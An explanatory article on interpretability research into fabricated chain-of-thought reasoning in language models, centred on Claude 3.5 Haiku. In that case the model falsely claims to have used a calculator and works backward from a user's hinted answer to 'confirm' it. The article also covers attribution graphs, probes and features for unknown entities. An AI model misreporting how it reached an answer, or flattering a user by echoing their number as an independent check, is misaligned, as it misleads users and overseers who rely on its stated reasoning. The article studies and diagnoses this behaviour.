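# Internal evidence that a language model has fabricated its reasoning

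## What counts as fabricated reasoning, and how researchers look inside a model

When a problem has several steps, large language models often write out their reasoning before or alongside the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It often improves the answer, and people also read it to find out how the model reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. The model cannot work that out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and supplied a number. The researchers examined the model's internal activity and found no evidence of a calculation, and the number looked like a guess.

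Fabricated reasoning consists of written steps that a model presents as the source of its answer, although it either did not perform them or chose them to reach an answer it already had. Faithful reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Checking whether the answer is correct does not distinguish the two because, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) points out, a correct answer can come from real multi-step work or from a shortcut.

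### Mistakes, false facts and omissions

Many wrong answers involve no fabrication. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 on the page, makes a carrying error and gets 398 instead of 408. The error did lead to the answer, and a reader who checks the working will find it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, would still class this reasoning as unfaithful, because its definition requires reasoning to be procedurally sound as well as causally relevant and complete. That standard is too strict for detecting fabrication, because it excludes reasoning that accurately shows how the model made its mistake.

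Their test of causal relevance is more useful here. A step is irrelevant to the conclusion if the model still reaches the same conclusion after the step is replaced with its opposite. But a fabricated step can pass this test as relevant. If a model invents a cosine and then multiplies it by 5, changing the invented value will change the final answer. The step is still a fabrication, because the stated calculation did not produce the value.

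A false statement on its own is not fabricated reasoning either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. This was a plausible wrong guess, and the model gave no account of how it reached that answer. If it had also said that it had looked through his list of publications, that claim would have been fabricated reasoning.

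Every chain leaves something out, since a few lines of English can't describe all the arithmetic inside a network. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can skip much of it and still tell a reader something useful. The omission is a problem when the missing part is the real source of the answer. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false line giving the sum as 32. The model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning that line, so the number looks like the result of the model's own addition.

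Some cases are hard to classify. Barez and colleagues also describe a chain that gives the hypotenuse as 16 but later adds 13 instead, without comment. They take this as a sign that the final answer came from computation outside the written steps. The mismatch shows that the written 16 played no part in the final sum, but not whether the model made it up or miscalculated it.

### Bullshitting and motivated reasoning

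Lindsey and colleagues call the calculator case "bullshitting", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead the listener away from it, but a bullshitter needs no such belief. He says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he cares little whether it is true.

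Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still defective because of "how it was made". Similarly, a model that guesses a cosine might get it right. Lindsey and colleagues mention that the cosine of a random number tends to fall near 1 or −1, and that a model could have learned this from its training data, which would improve its guesses. A correct guess is still bullshit if the model claims to have used a calculator, and grading the answer would not reveal this.

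Frankfurt was writing about people, who have purposes and something to hide. Whether a language model has either is a separate and much harder question, but the diagnosis does not depend on the answer. His account still applies to how the text was produced. The model stated a result as if it had calculated it, but nothing in the process made that result depend on the true value. Frankfurt's explanation of why there is so much bullshit also applies. He thinks people cannot avoid it when circumstances make them talk about things they do not know, and a model that has begun answering a question beyond its abilities is in roughly that position.

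In motivated reasoning, the model starts with an answer and produces steps that lead to it. The answer usually comes from a hint, which is anything in the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that he has already worked the problem out and got 4. In another version of the cosine problem, the model took such a hint and worked backward from it to a value that would fit. The model may therefore do real arithmetic, but in the opposite direction from the arithmetic it writes out.

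### Why a model may have no answer to give

A model can lack an answer because it never learned the fact. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. If training left no usable trace of who wrote a paper, thinking longer will not recover it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks which found that chains of thought help a great deal with mathematics and symbolic logic but often hardly at all with questions that mainly test knowledge.

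The other reason is that the calculation has too many steps in sequence, and this one takes some explaining. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. For each new token it makes one forward pass, in which information travels up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector at that position, the residual stream, and later layers read from it. With h for the residual stream, each layer performs two updates:

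h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h).

A layer can do a huge number of computations in parallel, but it cannot send its results back to an earlier layer in the same pass. So if each step of a 200-step calculation needs the result of the one before, the model can run out of layers before finishing.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized and proved this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how much serial computation it can do. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on test problems. A single layer was enough to find whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum, which is easy to do in parallel. On tasks thought to be inherently serial, such as repeatedly squaring a number, models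 with written steps succeeded with a modest number of layers, while models without them needed a very large number or failed outright.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial work fits into one pass of a model by counting the longest chain of basic operations between one readable token and the next. Operations that can run side by side count once, and adding up n numbers counts as log₂ n operations because pairs can be added at the same time. For example, a layer of four neurons that each multiply four inputs by their weights, add up the products and apply a simple threshold has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is 4,490 operations for the smallest model counted and 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each can handle.

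These are upper bounds, and what models learn to do in one pass appears to be far more modest. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests how many steps ahead models can plan without writing anything. They plan further than earlier work suggested, but not nearly as far as small models trained on a graded series of easy and hard problems, which plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning is growing, at about half the rate an earlier study measured for software tasks completed with written reasoning. A result for Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not hold for a newer system, and an investigator has to establish what the particular model can do in one pass.

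### Computing on the page

Writing steps out gets around the limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack. To find the cosine of 23,423 (taking the number as radians), a person with pencil and paper would first subtract the 3,727 whole turns, leaving about 5.57 radians, and then approximate the cosine of that remainder. The second step can't start until the first is finished. A model that managed the subtraction and wrote down 5.57 could read it in a fresh pass and begin the second step there. Pan and colleagues describe one mechanism that researchers have found for this, in which attention heads attend to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5", so the written text serves as the model's memory.

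A model may compute an answer only as it writes out the steps, so finding no trace of the answer beforehand does not show that it fabricated its reasoning. To detect fabrication, researchers need to look inside the model as it writes the step in question and check whether the inputs named in the text led to the output. Li and colleagues' theorem cannot settle this, because it concerns what written steps make possible, and a given model may still write steps it never carried out.

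### Looking inside

While processing text, a network computes a large set of numbers called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to something a person can recognise, such as the state of Texas or the idea of a capital city.

Anthropic's method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), uses a replacement model in which a large set of trained features stands in for the original model's MLP neurons. On its own, the replacement only roughly matches the original. The best version for a small 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version that uses the original's attention patterns and adds correction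 terms for the features' errors. Its outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues note that the two models may still produce them through different mechanisms.

The researchers use the local version to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. The strength of each link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only those that matter most for the output.

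Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers Austin. It might have memorised the answer or first identified the state as Texas, and the graph showed both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the path through Texas was still a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it with an intervention, which means deliberately changing activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This would be hard to explain unless the model was using the state to find the capital.

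Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia presents their work. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs and runs interventions on them.

The method misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that the model used a number from the user's hint without showing why the model attended to the hint. And a calculation that is absent from the graph may have run somewhere the graph doesn't cover. Lindsey and colleagues leave that possibility open for the guessed cosine. A path that survives an intervention is therefore good evidence that a calculation happened, but a missing path is weaker evidence that it didn't.

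### Present or used

Training a probe takes less compute. Researchers collect activations from many examples, label them (for instance, as questions the model can or cannot answer), and train a small classifier to tell the groups apart. They often score the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

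A high AUC on fresh examples shows that the activations contain the information, or at least something correlated with it, but not that the model uses it. Pan and colleagues report a study of LLaMA-2, an older family of models from Meta, on questions like the Dallas one. The models reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to apply it to the second half of the question. A probe could therefore detect that fact accurately even when the model doesn't use it to answer. Similarly, a probe might detect that the model lacks an answer even though its text expresses full confidence.

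Researchers can test whether a model relies on an internal state by intervening to change that state and checking whether the answer changes in the predicted way. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, because the design of their interventions guarantees some of the effects on features in earlier layers.

An investigator who suspects that a model fabricated its reasoning can use these tools to investigate four questions. Did anything in the model's activations indicate that it lacked the answer? Did the calculation described in the text take place, either within a forward pass or in the text itself? Did the answer come from a hint? If there was internal uncertainty, did the text convey it to the reader? The answers can occur in almost any combination. For example, a model may invent a calculation without any internal sign of doubt, or do real arithmetic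 to support a number the user supplied.

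## Tracing a written step to its source: the cosine problem

The invented calculator reading comes from one of three Claude 3.5 Haiku responses that Lindsey and colleagues compared. In each response, the model writes 8 as the first digit after a decimal point. The researchers computed an attribution graph for that digit in all three. The written reasoning barely shows how different the graphs are.

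### Three responses that contain an 8

The task in every prompt is to find the floor of a product, meaning the product rounded down to a whole number. Every prompt ends with the instruction "Think step by step but be brief."

The easy prompt asks for floor(5*(sqrt(0.64))), and the user adds, "I worked it out by hand and got 4, but want to be sure." The model writes that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, multiplies that by 5 to get 4, and notes that the floor of 4 is 4. It then correctly confirms the user's answer.

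Another prompt is to compute floor(5*cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. The model writes that 23,423 is a large number of radians and that cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Then it writes "Using a calculator" and gives the cosine as −0.8939. It multiplies this by 5 to get −4.4695 and rounds down to −5. The multiplication and rounding are correct, so the only error is in the cosine value.

The last prompt repeats the cosine question and adds the user's sentence about getting 4. This time the model first writes that the cosine will lie between −1 and 1, that multiplying it by 5 will give something between −5 and 5, and that floor means rounding down. It then states that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 to get 4, takes the floor of 4, which is 4, and ends by "confirming your calculation".

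The square-root response and the hinted cosine response look very similar. Both answer a user who claims to have got 4, have 0.8 at the decisive step, and reassure the user at the end. A reader who can't evaluate cosines has no reason to trust one more than the other. The two cosine responses, however, give −5 and 4 for the same expression.

### What the cosine really is

The correct value depends on the unit. In radians, taking away the 3,727 full turns leaves 5.568, which is 0.715 short of another full turn. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so:

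cos(23423) = cos(0.715) ≈ 0.755, and 5 × 0.755 ≈ 3.78, whose floor is 3.

In degrees, 65 full turns take up 23,400 and leave 23:

cos(23°) ≈ 0.921, and 5 × 0.921 ≈ 4.60, whose floor is 4.

The calculator reading of −0.8939 is wrong in both radians and degrees, including its sign. The 0.8 is harder to judge. It equals neither cosine, but the cosine in radians, 0.755, rounds to 0.8 at one decimal place, so someone checking the response might take it for a rough but honest calculation that went wrong because the model rounded too early. In degrees, the cosine is wrong but the final answer is correct. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, calls the hint incorrect. That is true in radians, which is the usual convention when no unit is given and the unit the model named when it had no hint.

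Any cosine from 0.8 up to, but not including, 1 would give a floor of 4, so the hint alone doesn't force the model to write 0.8. Solving 5c = 4 by dividing the user's answer by 5 gives exactly 0.8. The model may have calculated the cosine crudely or divided the hint by 5, and the written response fits both explanations.

### Where each 8 came from

In the square-root graph, features for the number 64 and for taking a square root feed into features that represent the root of 64 being 8. These feed into "say 8" features, which raise the probability of the token "8". The model had already written "0.", so only the digit remained. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model really computed the root.

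In the graph for the hinted cosine response, features for "4", "5", dividing by 5 and solving an equation lead to a group that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which leads to "say 8". The 4 comes from the user's sentence. The 5 comes partly from the question and partly from the model's own earlier line about multiplying by 5. That line reads like preparation for a forward calculation, but it also supplied a number for the backward one. The graph therefore shows the cosine being worked out from the 4, although the written response presents the 4 as the result of the cosine.

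The graph for the unhinted response contains much less. Its simplified version has features for a 0 and for numbers that begin "0.", but no sign of a calculation starting from 23,423. The researchers interpret this as the model guessing.

These diagrams involve much human judgment. The researchers sort related features into groups by hand, and a label such as "4 / 5 → 0.8" is their interpretation of what the features respond to. But they settled the groups and labels before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the diagram to suit the results.

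The model also works backward from a goal in harmless settings. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that plan, it wrote one that ended in "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Writing a line this way isn't misleading, because nobody reads verse as a derivation of its last word. In the cosine response, by contrast, the model presents 0.8 as a fact about 23,423 and then uses it to confirm the number it had worked backward from.

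### Suppressing parts of the path

As in the Dallas example, the researchers tested the path by intervening in the original model. They cut off the hinted response after "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and looked at what the model would write next. Without intervention, the model gave 8 a probability of 67% and 9 a probability of 13%.

They then suppressed five groups of features, one at a time, by setting them to −5 times their normal activity: "4", "5", "divide by 5", "4 / 5 → 0.8" and "say 8". The most likely next token became 4 in three experiments (with probabilities of 97%, 89% and 80%), 3 in one (61%) and 9 in one (45%). The probability of 8 fell to 9% in the experiment where 9 was most likely, and in the other four 8 was no longer among the six most likely tokens. Suppressing a group also lowered the activity of the features that came after it in the graph.

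The results for "4" and "divide by 5" are more informative than the result for "say 8". The "say 8" features promote the token 8, so the model predictably writes 8 less often without them. Suppressing either the "4" or the "divide by 5" features also moved the model away from 0.8, even though a model that had calculated the cosine and rounded it would not need the user's 4 at this point, and the problem as written never requires division.

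The new answers also hint at the mechanism. In three of the experiments, the model was about to write 0.4, plausibly because it still had access to the user's 4 but no longer divided it, and so copied it unchanged. This is only an inference from the digits. Setting features to −5 times their normal level is also a drastic intervention that could disturb the output for unrelated reasons. A test that leaves the activations alone would be better.

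### Changing the answer the user claims

If the model gets its cosine by dividing the user's answer by 5, then a different claimed answer should produce a different cosine, which can be checked without looking inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the 4 in the user's sentence with 1, 2 and 3, and did the same in the square-root prompt. The table gives the results, with the original prompts in the last row.

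| Answer the user claims | Cosine the model writes | Final answer to the cosine problem | Square root the model writes | Final answer to the square-root problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

This is strong evidence, mainly because the cosine of 23,423 can't depend on the user's answer. The model gave four different values for it, so it did not calculate at least three of them. Rounding 0.755 doesn't explain the 0.8 either, since a model that had calculated the cosine and rounded it would have written 0.8 every time.

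The cosine values the model wrote are also what backward division would produce. At one decimal place, exactly two cosines would let the model agree with each of the four claimed answers. For a claimed answer of 1, they are 0.2 and 0.3, because 5 × 0.2 is 1 and 5 × 0.3 is 1.5, whose floor is 1. The model always wrote the value equal to the claim divided by 5, as the graph predicts. If it had chosen between the two at random, it would have done this for all four claims once in 16 tries. I would not put much weight on the 1 in 16, because a model might prefer products that come out whole for other reasons.

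The test also runs on the original model with ordinary text, so it avoids the errors that a replacement model can introduce into attribution graphs. The square-root prompt serves as a control. When the user added the same sentence with the same wrong numbers, the model still gave 0.8 for the root and 4 for the final answer. So the model doesn't adopt every number a user mentions, but it did adopt the user's number on the cosine problem, where it had no way to work out the digit itself.

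Some of the control responses, however, contain a false statement. When the user claimed 1, the model pointed out the disagreement, repeated its working and kept to 4. When the user claimed 2 or 3, it wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, which was false, and then gave 4 anyway. The researchers call this bizarre. A response can therefore contain an honestly computed step and a false remark about that step, so it is safer to call particular steps "faithful" than whole responses.

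The user asked for a check, and the model gave him his own number back as if it were an independent result. It may be reasonable to rely on someone who has done a calculation you can't do yourself, but that would justify an answer such as "I can't check this, but you got 4", not a claim to have checked it.

The test used two problems and three alternative hints, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. The problems are at opposite extremes of difficulty, since one needs a familiar square root and the model can't solve the other. The model could switch from calculating to using the hint at any difficulty in between.

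### How secure the guess is

For the unhinted response, the researchers make two claims that need different amounts of evidence. The first is that the model did not use a calculator. It had no access to one, so its statement that it used one is false regardless of the graph. The second is that the model guessed −0.8939, and this claim depends on the graph containing no calculation of that value.

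The model may have tried to compute the cosine and failed without the tracing method detecting the attempt. The method loses information at every step, so it does worst on long chains of internal reasoning, and finding the cosine of 23,423 would take such a chain. The square-root graph shows that the method can detect arithmetic in a very similar prompt, but that arithmetic required recalling only a single fact.

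A real calculation might also look unfamiliar. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Someone searching the graph for the addition method taught in schools would not find it, even though the model does add the numbers.

There is also something between a calculation and a blind guess, which is the statistical knowledge that the researchers mention. For a random angle, the chance that the cosine is at least x in size, ignoring its sign, is

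P(|cos θ| ≥ x) = (2/π) · arccos(x).

This gives about 29% for a first decimal digit of 9, 12% for an 8 and 6% for a 0. A model that had learned this pattern would assign the highest probability to 9 and the next highest to 8, so −0.8939 would be an unremarkable guess, based on some knowledge of cosines in general but none of this particular one. In the hinted response, 8 was instead about five times as likely as 9, which fits the other evidence that the hint was responsible.

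The model most likely guessed, given the wrong sign and the missing path. The evidence that it worked backward in the hinted case is considerably stronger, though, because the researchers found a path, disrupted it and correctly predicted the effects of other hints.

### What one well-chosen example can establish

The cosine problem suits this method unusually well because an attribution graph explains one output token at a time, and here the honesty of the reasoning depends on a single digit. Lindsey and colleagues note that reasoning often runs over several sentences or paragraphs with no obvious token to examine. They had not extended the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, and *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before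 they answer.

The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial and say they studied it with a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor who reads a long derivation without knowing which step is suspicious has a harder job. The researchers leave open whether fabricated reasoning has internal signs that recur across prompts, which an automated classifier would need.

The published cases come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked, and the researchers call them a biased sample. This bias matters less for the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward on this prompt than for claims about frequency. One demonstrated case is enough to show that something can happen, and the evidence from the interventions and the varied hints would be just as convincing if a hundred other graphs had been unreadable. But because of the bias, the study can't be used to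 estimate how often the model fabricates reasoning, and the researchers don't claim that it can.

Even the successful graphs are incomplete. The replacement model's 30 million features miss part of the original model's activity, and the corrections for this appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect the output but have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs they chose to highlight. So although the interventions show that the division by 5 is an important influence on the 8, it may be one of several.

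The graphs are also little help in working out why something did not happen, because they don't normally show inactive features. For example, we can't easily use them to learn why the model didn't say it couldn't find the cosine, even though the same researchers found "can't answer" features active on other prompts.

### Why the model attended to the hint

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the hinted response doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's 4. They suggest that features related to sycophancy, or to using hints, might be involved, but they can't test this with their graphs, which treat attention patterns as fixed.

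Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A transformer's attention layers contain many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier position a score and draws most on the positions that score highest. Write x for the residual stream at the position that is looking, y for the residual stream at the position it may look at, and W for a matrix that belongs to the head. In the basic case, the score is

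score = xᵀ W y.

Kamath and colleagues break x and y down into features, so that x is roughly a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … and y is roughly b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, where a and b say how active each feature is. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

score ≈ the sum over all pairs of aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ), plus terms for a constant bias and for the part the features miss.

The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend. The researchers also measure how much each head contributes to each link in the graph to pick out the heads worth examining. For the cosine problem, one would find the heads that carry the user's 4 to the point where the model writes the digit, then list their largest pairs. A feature for "an answer the user proposed" near the top of that list would support the conjecture about hints.

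The researchers tried the method on several prompts that the earlier graphs had failed to explain. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and chose B, 1945. The old graph showed only that the B in the answer came from the B in the question. The new analysis found attention heads that attend to features for "correct answer", and the model's choice changed when the researchers weakened those features on option B and added them to another option. But they could not fully explain how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that part of the graph.

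In a case closer to a user wanting an answer confirmed, the researchers asked the model whether 18 + 5 = 23. Some heads responded when the stated numbers fit together and others when they clashed, and the model used features for numbers that are 5 apart. The researchers had expected the model to add 18 and 5 and compare the result with 23, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Kamath and colleagues take this as support for the view that models have separate mechanisms for checking an answer and for computing one. A model can therefore confirm an answer after a real check without having done the calculation. It is unknown whether any such check ran when the user proposed 4 for the cosine problem.

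The cosine prompt is not among their cases, so the gap remains, although there is now a tool that might fill it. Positions compete for attention, but the tool explains each position's score separately. To learn why the model used the 4 instead of trying to use 23,423, a researcher would have to compare the scores by hand, including the negative terms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, ACC++, which looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. It works from a single forward pass without a replacement model, which would remove one source of error from any analysis of the cosine prompt.

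### Other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is not an open model, so outside researchers can't recompute these graphs. They can do a similar study with the *circuit-tracer* library on open models that already have trained replacement features. No one seems to have published a replication of the full three-way comparison in an open model. A replication would first need a model that both guesses the cosine and follows the hint, which is easy to check because the varied-hint test only requires sending prompts.

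The result may also look different in newer systems. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and the prompt told it to be brief, which discouraged it from working the problem out on the page. A model that writes more could subtract the 3,727 turns, see that the angle is 0.715 short of a full turn, and use the standard approximation for small angles:

cos(0.715) ≈ 1 − 0.715²/2 + 0.715⁴/24 ≈ 0.755.

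Each of these steps is ordinary arithmetic that a reader can verify. A model that carried them out would reach 3.78 and could tell the user that 4 is wrong, at least in radians. A model connected to a real calculator could truthfully write "using a calculator", and a reader could check that claim against the record of its tool calls, without an attribution graph.

A missing path is weaker evidence of a guess in newer models that answer without showing their work. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger Anthropic model, scored 45% on a set of maths problems when it answered directly and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added as filler. Adding 300 words of meaningless Latin-style text had the same effect. The filler contains no information about the problems, so the model probably used the additional positions for computation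 that never appeared in the text. If a model like that gave a cosine without visible working, an empty-looking graph would not be enough to show that it had made the number up.

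## Checking whether the model registers that it lacks the answer

The cosine graphs show where Claude 3.5 Haiku's digits came from, but not whether anything in its activations indicated that it couldn't do the calculation. If a model's activations differ when it lacks an answer, a monitor could look for that difference without tracing every written step. The clearest evidence of such differences comes from questions about people, films and other named things, where it is fairly easy to establish what a model knows.

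### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each one. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They accept that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly about a name it has no information on.

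To find features, they used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, the a in front of it is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the number of active features, so nearly all the a's are zero for any piece of text.

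At the last token of each name, the researchers recorded which features were active. They scored every feature as a detector of unknown names:

score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

A feature could score well overall by responding only to obscure songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The same procedure with the subtraction reversed gave a feature for known names. The best candidates came from the middle layers.

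In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name feature responds to Michael Jordan, "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, as expected.

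Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect what a model does. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names while adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. With the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, for all four types of name. With the known-name feature, it declined slightly less often than usual. For example, it normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but with the known-name feature added it made up an answer. The researchers compared this steering with the effect of ten random features. They also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

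These interventions were strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. But the result from the altered weights supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on adding an oversized vector. The autoencoders also came from the base model, before the chat training that teaches a model to decline. This suggests that chat training made use of a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the base model already had.

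The features also affect recall. In these models, early attention heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads carry facts about it from that token to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and they single out head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 of the smaller Gemma. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name, even for famous names, and adding the known-name feature increased it. The cause of a refusal produced by steering is therefore somewhat ambiguous. The feature may push the model towards declining, or it may stop the later heads from retrieving the fact, leaving the model without an answer.

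The system works when the model refuses to answer, so the researchers set refusals aside and looked for features that were more or less active before incorrect answers than before correct ones. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, they found one that also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report saying that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Its activity separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73. So there was often some internal sign of a missing answer before the model guessed, but a monitor that relied on this feature alone would make many mistakes.

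### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how they connect. They used a made-up person, Michael Batkin, as an example. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball, which is reasonable because the sentence calls for a sport. When they put the same thing as a user's question in a dialogue, the model output an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

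The attribution graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sports push the model to name a sport. A group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or says it has too little information, opposes them. This group is on by default because features that respond to almost any dialogue between a user and an assistant activate it directly. "Unknown name" features strengthen its activation, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

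When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features. Both groups inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "basketball". The model declines by default unless something it recognises switches that default off, so it doesn't have to detect that it lacks an answer in order to decline.

The researchers tested this by changing the activity of one group at a time. The table gives the strength of each change as a multiple of the group's activity in whichever of the two original prompts activated it more.

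| Person in the question | Change | What the model was most likely to write next |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | The start of an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at 5× | Chess (51%), with an apology at 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess (88%) |
| Jordan | None | Basketball (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at 20× | The start of an apology (54%), with basketball at 34% |
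| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | The start of words such as "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" or "Playoffs" (91%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at 20× | Basketball (99%) |

The results for Batkin support the proposed circuit well, because three different changes that should weaken the refusal all led the model to invent a sport. The results for Jordan are more mixed. Suppressing "known answer" produced some words that express doubt, but also "Playoffs", which doesn't. At −20 times the usual activity, it is also hard to tell how much of the change was doubt rather than disruption.

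The experiment in the last row failed. According to the graph, "unknown name" features strengthen "can't answer" features, so turning up the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model towards an apology. The model still answered basketball, and stronger steering broke it before it produced a refusal. The "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their level in the Batkin prompt. The "known answer" features remained fully active and may have suppressed them. Lindsey and colleagues conclude more cautiously that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they cite the high steering strengths needed in most of the experiments as further evidence.

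### Recognising a name without having the answer

This kind of circuit will fail when the model recognises the subject of a question but doesn't have the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues think this is what happened when the model credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. They compared his case with that of Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

When asked to name a paper by Batson, the model apologised and said it had no reliable information about one. None of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers turned them up to 5 times their reference level, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still wouldn't give a title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business. The model therefore needed stronger steering to invent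 a title than to treat Batson as familiar.

In the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" features were active without steering, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which became more active when the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features. With enough suppression, the model apologised instead of naming a paper. This is good evidence that recognising Karpathy's name helped prevent a refusal. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* calls such cases a "misfire", after which the model produces something plausible.

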